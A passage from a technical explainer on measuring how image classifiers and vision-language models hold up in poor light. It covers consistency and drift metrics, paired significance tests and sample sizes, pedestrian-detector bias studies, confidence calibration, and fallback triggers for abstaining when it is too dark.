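Counting flips per scene rather than per comparison makes a similar difference. Wani and colleagues made 24 altered versions of each picture by shifting, cropping, resizing or rotating it, or by placing text over it. The model changed 7.9 percent of its answers, but 37.6 percent of the pictures had at least one changed answer. Qwen3-VL-4B, a larger version of the model, was more accurate on the original pictures (65.4 percent compared with 61.7 percent), but it changed at least one answer on more of them (47.6 percent). Higher accuracy in good conditions therefore doesn't imply steadier answers.

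### How much accuracy varies between levels

Like Dai and Berleant, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, measure consistency by how little accuracy varies between conditions. They subtract the standard deviation from 1. Applied to light levels, their formula is

consistency = 1 − √(average of (accuracy at a level − mean accuracy)²)

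In the invented example, the mean accuracy is 0.87 and the accuracy at each level differs from it by 0.03, so the consistency is 0.97. The same classifier has an agreement rate of 0.82. Fan and colleagues define the formula for a single picture and its scores under each condition. With their version, the 840 scenes that are right both times or wrong both times get 1, and the 160 that are right only once get 0.5, so the average is 0.92. A test report that gives a consistency score without the formula is of little use, because the same classifier can get 0.97 or 0.92 depending on which formula is used.

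The score also ranges only from 0.5 to 1, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is never above 0.5. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90 to 40 percent in five equal steps still scores 0.83, while one that is 40 percent accurate at every level scores 1 because its accuracy doesn't vary.

Real models can score well in this way. Fan and colleagues tested 21 vision-language models on pictures in which the position, size, orientation or background of an object changed, though not the light. Their overall robustness score combined the formula with the similarity of the answers and with grades from a language model. When the object's position changed, Phi3-Vision named 1.5 percent of the objects correctly. Random guesses among the 90 possible names would be right 1.1 percent of the time. Its robustness score was 96.8. Molmo-7B-D named 26.0 percent correctly and scored 91.1,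 so a ranking by robustness would put the nearly useless model ahead. (GPT-4o came first on both measures, with 31.5 percent and 98.3.)

Vision-language models raise a further problem, because two answers may mean the same thing in different words. One of Fan and colleagues' measures divides the number of words that two answers share by the total number of distinct words across the two. "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" share three of five words and score 0.6, although they contradict each other. The formula also compares each answer with itself, so six answers with no words in common would still average one sixth. Testers can avoid these problems by making the model choose from a fixed list, as Wani and colleagues did, and then counting labels as they would for any classifier.

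### Comparing scores and features instead of labels

A label flips only when another score overtakes the highest one, so a model can come close to a flip at L3 without any change in its label. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, shows how close it came. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a flip is possible only if

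margin in good light ≤ √2 × distance moved by the scores

The scores here are the raw ones, before the network scales them to add up to 1. The distance D is the square root of the sum of their squared changes. The label flips only if a fall in the top score and a rise in a rival score together close the margin, and those two changes can add up to at most √2 × D. If the margin is 3 and the distance is 2, the margin can shrink by at most 2.83, so the label cannot change. A tester who records the margin at every light level can see which scenes' labels are likely to flip if the light falls further.

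Kalita and Singh also measure how much confidence changes:

confidence deviation = average of |confidence in good light − confidence in the altered image|

This measure compares the highest score each time, whatever label it belongs to, so a model that goes from "stop sign" at 0.80 to "speed limit" at 0.80 has a deviation of zero. A better measure tracks the score of the original label, which falls from 0.80 to 0.20 or less in this example.

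Other measures compare the network's internal features. Before it chooses a label, a network turns the picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures with similar content usually get similar embeddings. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, scaled every embedding to length 1 and measured how far apart the embeddings of different versions of a picture lie. Their measures run from 0 for identical embeddings to 1:

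cosine measure = (1 − smallest cosine similarity between any two versions) / 2

distance measure = largest distance between any two versions / 2

DivergenceRadius = radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions

The distance measure is the square root of the cosine measure. DivergenceRadius differs from both when the versions spread in several directions. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a unit circle have a cosine similarity of −0.5 to each other, so the cosine measure is 0.75, but the smallest ball around them has a radius of 1. These measures don't require correct labels, but they do require access to the inside of the network, which testers don't have for many commercial models.

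Liu and colleagues tested six networks with nine kinds of alteration. They built classifiers on two of the networks and compared the drift of the embeddings with the loss of accuracy. Across the nine kinds of alteration, the correlation between average drift and average loss was 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. They also used half of the pictures to fit a line that predicts accuracy from drift, and its errors on the other half were small. These errors would be easier to judge if compared with those of a simple guess, such as predicting the average accuracy for every picture.

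The result is promising for tests with few labels, because drift could show which light levels most need labelled pictures. The evidence doesn't yet cover darkness, since Liu and colleagues used the brightness range from ImageNet-C, which makes pictures lighter. The classifier built on CLIP lost only 2.1 points under this change. Each correlation also comes from nine averages for a single classifier, so a tester would have to check the relationship again for another model or for real dark photographs.

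A model can have low drift and still be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP so that JPEG compression would change its embeddings less. When they rewarded only stability, DivergenceRadius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 68.4 to 0.16 percent, presumably because the network had learned to give almost every picture the same embedding. When they also rewarded it for keeping its original embeddings of unaltered pictures, DivergenceRadius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0 percent.

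An answer can also stay the same while the embedding moves a long way. Wani and colleagues regard this as hidden instability. In their tests, small shifts moved the embedding of the model's answer by 4 percent of the typical distance between unrelated pictures, and text placed over the picture moved it by 78 percent. They acknowledge that this embedding also varies with the wording of the answer, so the 78 percent probably overstates the change in how the model processed the picture. A correct answer is just as good for the user whether or not the embedding has moved, so drift is more useful for finding weaknesses than for deciding whether a model passes.

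### Consistently wrong

A program that answers "no person" for every picture never changes its prediction when the light changes, and it may also have high overall accuracy. If 950 of 1,000 scenes have nobody in them, the program is 95 percent accurate at every light level, even though it misses the people in the other 50.

A detector can miss most people in the dark and still have a high agreement rate. Suppose it checks 1,000 scenes by day and again at night, and 50 of them contain a person. It finds the person in 40 scenes by day but in only 5 of those 40 at night, and is right about all the empty scenes both times. Only 35 of its 1,000 answers have changed, so its agreement rate is 96.5 percent, even though at night it misses seven of every eight people it found by day. Testers should therefore calculate accuracy and agreement separately for each kind of object that matters.

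Kalita and Singh found that classifiers for eye disease often repeated their mistakes when scans were slightly altered. They applied six mild changes, such as noise and blur, to retinal scans. Seven classifiers kept 91 to 94 percent of their labels but were right on only 57 to 66 percent of the scans. This was partly because the training and test sets had different proportions of each category. In the training data, 47 percent of the scans were normal and 8 percent showed drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, while the test set had equal numbers of all four categories. A classifier biased towards "normal" can repeat the same mistake on every version of a diseased scan. Correcting for the difference in proportions closed about 40 percent of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

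One of the six changes also raised the agreement, because rotating these tiny scans by two degrees left them exactly as they were. For the four classifiers with published figures for each change, leaving out the rotation lowers the average share of labels that stayed the same from 92.3 to 90.7 percent. Testers should check that every step in a series alters the picture that reaches the model.

Some researchers want to use consistency as a substitute for correct labels. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that every vision-language model tested, including leading commercial ones, gave unstable answers when the picture or the question changed slightly. In one example, shifting the picture by two pixels changed a "yes" to a "no". The paper proposes using stability as a sign that an answer is correct. This is somewhat logical, because two different answers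 cannot both be right.

Kalita and Singh's results suggest that an unchanged label is only weak evidence that the label is right. They measured how often a correctly classified image gets a higher score than a wrongly classified one, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary pictures, the share of labels that stayed the same reached 0.70, while the model's plain confidence reached 0.88. Consistency scores did better than the margin on pictures with added noise, which is closer to poor light, but not on pictures changed in other ways. A changed label can still point to a scene that needs checking.

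### A minimum set of measures

The table lists the measures that a test with correct labels should report for each light level or for the whole range, with their values in the 1,000-scene example.

| Measure | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each level, overall and for each important kind of object | How often is the model right in this light? | 90% and 84% overall |
| Number of scenes that go from right to wrong, and from wrong to right | What does the darkness cost, and do gains hide part of the loss? | 110 and 50 |
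| Agreement rate with the well-lit reference | How often does the darkness leave the answer unchanged? | 82% |
| Share right at every required level | In how many scenes does the model work throughout? | 79% |
| Flips per scene | How often would the answer change as the light falls? | 0.18 |

Measuring flips matters most for a system that keeps running while the light changes, such as a car at dusk, and isn't needed for an app that takes one picture at a time. The table omits the spread of accuracy because readers can calculate it from the accuracies, which are more informative.

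Without correct labels, the tester can report only the agreement rate, the flips, and how often the model gives each label at each light level, and should report all three. If the scenes are the same but "no person" rises from 60 percent of answers in good light to 95 percent in the dark, the model is probably falling back on a default answer.

The tester should also keep the full grid of labels and publish it where possible, because readers cannot reconstruct it from the averages. With the grid and the correct labels, they can calculate every measure in the table.

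## How many images are needed, and what averages hide

The full grid of labels describes only the scenes tested. Another 1,000 scenes would give somewhat different figures, so the tester has to work out how large that difference could be before attributing a drop to the light. Its size depends on the number of scenes and on whether the same scenes appear at every light level.

### The same scenes at every light level

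Liang, Huang and colleagues (*Focus Where It Counts*, 2026) built a vision-language model for people with low vision that describes the most important objects in a scene first. To test it in poor light, they hand-picked 50 dark pictures from each of three collections and compared the results with those for the full test sets. The table shows, from 0 to 1, how much of the correct list of objects the descriptions named in the right order. Words with nearly the same meaning, such as "couch" and "sofa", count as the same.

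| Collection | Pictures in the full test set | Score on the full test set | Score on 50 dark pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience COCO | 1,659 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Salience Flickr | 1,745 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Salience VizWiz | 266 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that poor light mainly harms how the model ranks objects. They may be right, but the dark pictures, like those in ExDark, also differ from well-lit ones in what they show. A dark picture may show a crowded restaurant, for example, where the model might rank the objects badly in any light.

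The correct lists are also uncertain for dark pictures. A program called QAGNet ranked the objects for these lists, and the model uses QAGNet too, so darkness could distort both the model's answer and the list it is compared with. Four people with low vision checked 120 pictures, but Liang and colleagues chose those pictures at random rather than for their darkness.

An average over 50 pictures is also imprecise. Liang and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these scores. If the scores of single pictures typically differ from the average by 0.3, the average is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. Chance could then explain the drop of 0.05 on Salience Flickr, but would less easily explain the other two drops.

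A paired design avoids the difference in content because every scene appears at every light level, so the crowded restaurant counts equally in the bright and dark scores. For this model, a tester could digitally darken all 1,659 COCO pictures and keep the lists made from the bright originals.

### Is a drop of 6 points more than chance?

In the invented test of 1,000 scenes, 110 went from right to wrong in the dark and 50 went from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, shows whether luck could explain that imbalance. It ignores the 840 scenes that were right both times or wrong both times. If darkness had no effect on accuracy, each of the other 160 would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss, and about 80 would have gone each way. With b for the scenes that became wrong and c for those that became right,

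McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (110 − 50)² / 160 = 22.5

Luck alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5 of 100 tests. It produces a value of 22.5 or more about twice in a million, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The formula is an approximation, and calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better with fewer than about 25 changed scenes.

A large statistic doesn't mean a large drop. The tester also needs an interval for the size of the drop, which follows from the same counts and the number of scenes, n:

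standard error = √[(b + c) / n − ((b − c) / n)²] / √n = √(0.16 − 0.0036) / √1,000 = 0.0125

95 percent interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0125 = 0.06 ± 0.025

The drop for scenes of this kind is therefore probably between 3.5 and 8.5 points. If many testers repeated the test with new scenes, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true drop.

Pairing makes this interval narrower. With 1,000 scenes in good light and a different 1,000 in the dark, it would be 2.9 points either way, and the tester would need more than 1,400 scenes at each light level to reduce it to 2.5. Pairing helps more when fewer scenes change between right and wrong. If 62 scenes became wrong and 2 became right, the drop would still be 6 points, but the paired interval would be only 1.5 points either way.

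### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove stability

Suppose the tester had photographed only 100 scenes, and the model's answers went from right to wrong on 11 and from wrong to right on 5. The drop is again 6 points, but McNemar's statistic is 36 / 16 = 2.25, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84, so the tester could truthfully report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 14, so the test was too small to tell a harmless change from a serious one.

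McNemar's test can miss instability even with many scenes, because its statistic is zero whenever as many scenes become right as become wrong. A consistency test therefore also needs a confidence interval for the agreement rate. In the 1,000-scene example, where the agreement rate is 82 percent, that interval is about 2.4 points either way.

To support a claim of stability, the tester should accept the model only if the whole interval lies below the tolerated loss fixed in the test plan. The 1,000-scene result would pass with a tolerated loss of 10 points. It would not pass with 5, because the interval reaches 8.5. A short trial run gives rough values for the formula that estimates the number of scenes:

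scenes needed ≈ 3.84 × [(b + c) / n − ((b − c) / n)²] / (desired margin)²

With the figures above, a margin of 1 point either way takes about 6,000 scenes.

Testing several dark levels makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can be as high as 25 percent. The simplest remedy is to use a significance threshold of 1 percent for each test. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to several levels, can be used first to check whether accuracy differs between any of the levels.

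### What a test without failures supports

A model that recognises a stop sign in all 50 dark test scenes may still miss some in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

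For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. To support a rate below one in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million, 3 million. If one trial fails, supporting the one-in-1,000 claim takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. The test plan has to fix the number of trials in advance, because these figures don't apply if the tester keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough.

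The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. If 3,000 trials without a failure are spread evenly over six light levels, only 500 are at the darkest level, which is enough to support a failure rate below 0.6 percent at that level.

### Video frames are not independent trials

A camera that records 30 frames per second collects 3,000 frames in under two minutes, but they are not 3,000 independent trials. Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of pedestrians in single frames from dark streets. If its misses were independent, it would miss a pedestrian in five frames in a row with a probability of

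0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent

The random noise in the picture is new in each frame, but the pedestrian's dark coat, the distance and the broken street lamp hardly change in a sixth of a second. Suppose one pedestrian in five is hard to see and the detector misses these people in 90 percent of frames, while it misses the others in only 2.5 percent. It still misses 20 percent overall:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.20

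But the probability of missing a pedestrian in all five frames is now

0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.025⁵ ≈ 0.118, or about 12 percent

This is more than 300 times the first figure. If the detector always missed the same fifth of pedestrians, the probability would stay at 20 percent no matter how many frames it had.

A common formula estimates how many independent frames a clip is worth:

independent frames = m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

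Here m is the number of frames in a clip and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the example ρ is about 0.77, so five frames from one clip give about as much information on the average miss rate as 1.2 independent frames, and 30 give about as much as 1.3. A hundred clips of 30 frames are then equivalent to about 130 independent frames. Counting each scene once is safest for the rule of three. Intervals should come from resampling whole scenes, because resampling single frames treats near-copies as new evidence.

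### Darkness combined with blur, distance and weather

Six levels each of light, blur, distance and weather make 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. With 1,000 scenes, that is about 1.3 million images. The order in which software applies the changes can also matter, and testing different orders multiplies the total. A tester can avoid most of these extra tests by applying the changes in the order they occur in a real camera, with motion blur before sensor noise and compression last.

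TestifAI, the framework mentioned earlier, runs only part of such a grid and estimates the rest. Three changes with six strengths each, counting "none" as a strength, give 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 that have at most two changes and records whether the model was right on each picture. It then estimates accuracy for the 125 with all three changes by fitting a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees. To save more time, it processes pictures in batches of 100 and stops a test once the accuracy settles.

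Arif and colleagues tried TestifAI on four vision tasks and one language task, and ran all 216 combinations in full to check its estimates. Only the traffic-sign task included darkening, along with blur and video transmission errors. It used 12,630 pictures of 43 kinds of German road sign. On that task, TestifAI needed about 458,000 predictions instead of 2.7 million, or 83 percent fewer. On the other tasks it needed 58 to 73 percent fewer.

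TestifAI's reported overall error in estimated accuracy was below 7 percent. For individual combinations, more than 90 percent of estimates were within 10 points of the measured accuracy. However, that count includes combinations TestifAI had already run, so up to about 17 percent of the estimates for new combinations could have been off by more than 10 points. When all three changes were at strength 3 or more out of 5, the error in average accuracy reached 11 points on one task. Errors were larger and more variable for traffic signs than for most other tasks.

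An estimate of 85 percent could mean a true accuracy of 75 percent. An estimate this rough is good enough for choosing which combinations to test in full, but the tester should fully test any combination that decides whether the model passes. If testing can stop early, a model that is right on every picture may finish after a few hundred. By the rule of three, that is enough to support a failure rate below about 1 percent, but not below one in 1,000.

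The check for interacting changes also needs a correction, because it multiplies the accuracies under two separate changes and so counts the model's ordinary errors twice. If a model is right on 80 percent of unaltered pictures and neither change has any effect, multiplication predicts 64 percent under both changes instead of 80. Dividing the product by the accuracy on unaltered pictures gives the right figure.

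### Weak classes and sites

A good average can hide a model's failures in one place or on one kind of object. If a robot recognises obstacles in 98 percent of dark pictures at each of nine warehouses and 50 percent at a tenth, its average is 93 percent when each warehouse supplies the same number of pictures. The robot would pass a required minimum of 90 percent and still be unusable at the tenth warehouse.

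Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of sign and light level requires enough pictures in each group. If accuracy for one group is 84 percent, 50 pictures give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 points either way, and narrowing that to 5 points takes about 200 pictures. Testing 43 kinds of sign at six light levels with 200 pictures each would take 51,600 pictures. A tester who can't collect that many should focus on the groups where a mistake would do the most harm, such as stop signs at the darkest levels, and report which groups still have uncertain results.

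When results are split into many small groups, the lowest score is partly bad luck, so a surprisingly weak group needs a second test with new scenes before anyone redesigns the system because of it.

### Pedestrians of different ages and skin tones

Differences between groups of people matter most where a missed detection can kill someone. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs. Its first version reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.5 percentage points overall, 7.1 by day and 9.9 at night. The paper also found that the detectors missed children about 20 points more often than adults.

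The finding spread widely. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classed it as an incident but noted that car companies don't use exactly the software tested. In Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color*, the driverless-car company Waymo objected that its cars rely on more than cameras. One of the researchers responded to such doubts by arguing that companies usually build on the same open-source systems. Manufacturers don't publish the details of their systems, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the finding applies to them.

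*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a later version of the same work, no longer supports the claim about skin tone. The table shows its average miss rates in percent.

| Group | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Light-skinned pedestrians | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark-skinned pedestrians | 27.2 | 44.0 |

The gap between the skin-tone groups is 0.4 points over day and night together, and at night the detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often. Neither difference is statistically significant. Both versions list the same eight detectors and the same numbers of labelled pedestrians, so the reversal probably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors. The researchers have replaced the earlier 7.5-point result, so citing it as a current finding is out of date.

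The new averages still hide large differences between detectors and between day and night. At night, the four general-purpose detectors missed between 7 and 13 percent of light-skinned pedestrians, while the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed between 73 and 92 percent, so the average of 47 percent is far from the rate of any detector. The gap between women and men is 3.4 points at night and significant for six of the eight detectors, but averaging day and night together reduces it to 1.2 points, which looks negligible.

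A finding of no significant difference by skin tone is weak reassurance here too. The published night-time percentages are consistent with a sample of only 119 dark-skinned and 411 light-skinned pedestrians. If a detector misses about half of each group, samples of that size leave the difference in miss rates uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The night-time figures for children are consistent with a sample of only 71, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, and all eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults both by day and at night.

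Li and colleagues think children's smaller size in the picture may explain the gap. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) found support for this in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*. In a driving simulator, the detector DETR recognised small bodies less well, except when they were close to the car. The researchers varied fog rather than darkness in these runs, so the result doesn't show how much light matters. But it suggests that a test should include child-sized figures at the longest distance at which the car has to react.

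Their skin tone results from real photographs changed with the selection of pictures. They used FACET, a collection whose annotators recorded perceived skin tone and lighting. DETR did better on lighter skin in well-lit photographs but showed no significant gap in dimly lit ones. When they darkened the photographs digitally, DETR did best on the lightest skin tone and worst on the darkest at every level. But when they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in its correct detections.

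Photographs from different streets can't separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of clothing, distance and street lighting, and the light also affects how annotators judge skin tone. Pathiraja and colleagues avoided these problems with the simulator and found little difference by skin tone, but they had only one simulated pedestrian for each tone. A stronger test would photograph the same real people at every light level. Volunteers of different ages and skin tones would stand at the same marked distances, each in the same set of light and dark clothes, while the tester dims the lamps. Taking more photographs of each volunteer doesn't add people to the sample, so the number of volunteers limits what the tester can conclude about a group.

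Equal miss rates would not mean equal risk, because some groups may be on dark roads more often. *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States* analysed deaths from 2012 to 2017 and found that Black and Native American pedestrians were significantly more likely than White pedestrians to have been killed in darkness. The data cover road deaths, not detectors, but if that pattern persists, a detector that gets equally worse for everyone at night could still harm those groups more.

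## Whether a model can tell that it is too dark

A detector that misses half the pedestrians on a dark street does less harm if the system can identify when the detector is unreliable, because the car can then slow down or hand control to the driver. An unstable model may therefore still be usable if it abstains, or withholds answers that are likely to be wrong.

The classifier in the invented test was wrong on 160 of 1,000 dark scenes. If it abstains on 200 scenes that include 140 of its errors, 20 errors remain among 800 answers, and the error rate falls from 16 percent to 2.5 percent. If it abstains on 200 scenes at random, about 128 errors remain, and the error rate stays at about 16 percent. Abstaining helps only if some signal separates likely errors from likely successes, and the easiest signal to try is the model's own confidence.

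### Three scores for confidence

Suppose a model labels 100 dark pictures. It gives 60 of its labels a confidence of 0.95, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 20 of those are right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence lies from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

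ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers × |average confidence − accuracy|)

ECE = 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.50| = 0.09

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, looks at each answer separately. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The average over the 100 answers is 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25.

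Error-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 74 right and 26 wrong answers form 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,080 of them, and 724 are ties:

AUROC = (1,080 + 724 / 2) / 1,924 = 0.75

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 0.70 and 0.88 quoted earlier from Kalita and Singh are values of this measure.

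Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good AUROC. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.74, its ECE would be zero, because 74 of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could pick out the errors. Halving the model's actual confidences would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75, and a threshold set at half its old value would work as well as before. AUROC is therefore more useful for judging how well a model can abstain. Calibration matters when a system uses the confidence itself, for example to weigh the drawbacks of braking against the chance that a pedestrian is there.

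### Two small vision-language models in low light

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared two kinds of confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM on damaged pictures. Each model has about 2 billion parameters and can run on modest hardware. For each of 100 photographs from the Food101 collection, the models had to pick the name of the dish from four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

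Software altered the photographs in six ways, each at three strengths: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting, and shrinking followed by enlarging. With the unaltered pictures, that makes 19 conditions, or 1,900 answers per model and 3,800 in all. The low-light change multiplied the brightness by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.15 and added random noise. If the factors apply to finished pixel values, they correspond to losses of about 2.2, 3.8 and 6 stops.

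Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one. Internal confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 has an internal confidence of 0.8. Measuring internal confidence requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. SmolVLM produced a readable confidence number in only one of 15 trials, so Ferdous reports only its internal confidence.

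| | Unaltered | Brightness × 0.5 | × 0.3 | × 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2-VL, AUROC of stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL, AUROC of internal confidence | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| SmolVLM, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| SmolVLM, AUROC of internal confidence | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

At the darkest level, Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 0.22, no better than guessing. None of the other five changes reduced its accuracy below 0.87, or SmolVLM's below 0.74. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was still 0.87 at the darkest level, and it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its internal confidence fell by only 0.06 while its accuracy fell by 0.77. SmolVLM's internal confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84 while its accuracy more than halved.

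Neither signal was usable at that level. The 95 percent intervals for the AUROC of internal confidence run from 0.48 to 0.75 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.42 to 0.66 for SmolVLM, so both include chance. The interval for Qwen2-VL's stated confidence, 0.54 to 0.80, starts just above chance, but this helps little when so few answers are right. Even if a threshold selected a group of answers with twice the usual share of right ones, 56 percent of the group would be wrong.

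In milder conditions, internal confidence did much better. Ferdous reports an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 for Qwen2-VL, although the full results also include 0.82 and 0.85 under glare. Some of these figures are based on a single error. Qwen2-VL misnamed one unaltered picture, so the 0.92 there only measures how that one answer ranked against 99 right ones. Ferdous calls the gap between internal and stated confidence statistically robust in four conditions, but each has only one error, and resampling the same answers cannot show how a second error would have ranked. The evidence is stronger for the middle low-light level, the strongest blur and the strongest shrinking, which had seven or eight errors each. In those conditions, internal confidence scored 0.92 to 0.96 and stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.61, and the intervals don't overlap.

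Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration that uses one fixed setting to make all of a model's confidences more or less extreme. On unaltered pictures, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 0.90 and it was right 99 percent of the time, so the fitted setting raised its confidence. The setting in effect squared the odds, from 9 to 1 (0.90) to 81 to 1 (0.99), and the ECE on these pictures fell from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest pictures, the same setting raised confidence from 0.87 to 0.98, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Calibrating a model only on good pictures can therefore make it more overconfident in the dark.

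A single researcher ran this small study, using pictures of one kind of subject that were darkened by computer. Larger or newer models may behave differently. The models also had no way to decline to answer. Ferdous cites an earlier test of commercial models in which those that refused to answer about badly damaged pictures were better calibrated than those that guessed. An app for people with low vision could let its model answer "too dark to tell", and a tester could then count how often the model gives that answer at each light level.

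### Three triggers for a fallback

A fallback is what the system does when it should not rely on its camera, such as warning, slowing, stopping or handing over control. The model's internal confidence is one possible trigger for it. Ferdous recommends using this confidence when image damage is mild, but adds that a system that may face severe darkness needs to check image quality before the image reaches the model.

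Another option is a detector of unfamiliar images, which compares the network's internal values for a new picture with those for the training pictures and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. Im and colleagues used a similar distance to choose among photographs. Such a detector may react to a fault that nobody thought of, such as a cracked lens. But it may also react to an unfamiliar picture that isn't hard, such as one of an unusual car in bright sun. It can also miss errors on familiar pictures. If the training set contained many dark photographs, the detector may not react to a dark picture even where the network's answers are poor.

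The last option is to measure the light or the picture without using the model at all. A separate light sensor can do this, and so can the camera's own settings. Picture brightness can also serve if the tester corrects it for auto-exposure. With a fixed aperture, and brightness measured in linear light,

stops lost = log₂(increase in shutter time × increase in gain / change in picture brightness)

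If the camera has quadrupled both the shutter time and the gain and the picture is still only half as bright as the reference, the scene has lost log₂(16 / 0.5) = 5 stops of light. A black lorry that fills the frame would also raise this figure, and a bright shop window could keep it low even when the pavement beside the window is dark.

| Trigger | Most useful for | Likely to miss | Likely false alarms |
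|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | Hard objects in tolerable light | Severe darkness, if confidence barely falls | Right answers with low confidence |
| Detector of unfamiliar images | Faults that the designers did not foresee | Errors on familiar-looking pictures | Unusual but easy pictures |
| Light or image-quality measurement | Darkness, blur and grain | Hard objects in good light; glare, if it only measures brightness | Dark scenes that the model handles well |

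Suppose Qwen2-VL gets 900 unaltered pictures and 100 at the darkest level. At the accuracies in the study, it would make 9 errors on the unaltered pictures and 78 on the dark ones, an error rate of 8.7 percent across all 1,000. If a check for low light hands over all 100 dark pictures, the model makes 9 errors on the remaining 900, or 1 percent. Using the model's confidence instead would probably catch fewer of the 78 errors, because its confidence was only slightly lower in the dark.

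The light check's limit must come from the tests described in earlier sections. It is the darkest level at which the model still meets its pass mark. A system can combine this limit with a confidence threshold, but using both can cause more false alarms. If one trigger goes off needlessly in 2 percent of good scenes and the other in 3 percent, the driver may get a needless warning in up to 5 percent of them.

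### Choosing the threshold

To set a confidence threshold, the tester sorts the labelled test pictures by the classifier's confidence, hands over those with the lowest confidence first, and records the error rate among the remaining answers. These are invented results for the classifier that made 160 errors in 1,000 dark scenes.

| Handed over | Answers kept | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
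| 0% | 1,000 | 160 | 16.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 800 | 56 | 7.0% |
| 30% | 700 | 28 | 4.0% |
| 40% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |

The tester plots the share of answers handed over on the horizontal axis and the error rate among the rest on the vertical axis. If confidence carried no information about errors, the line would stay flat at 16 percent. If every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one, the line would reach zero at 16 percent handed over. The same plot can compare triggers, since the trigger with the lower line leaves fewer errors for the same number of handovers.

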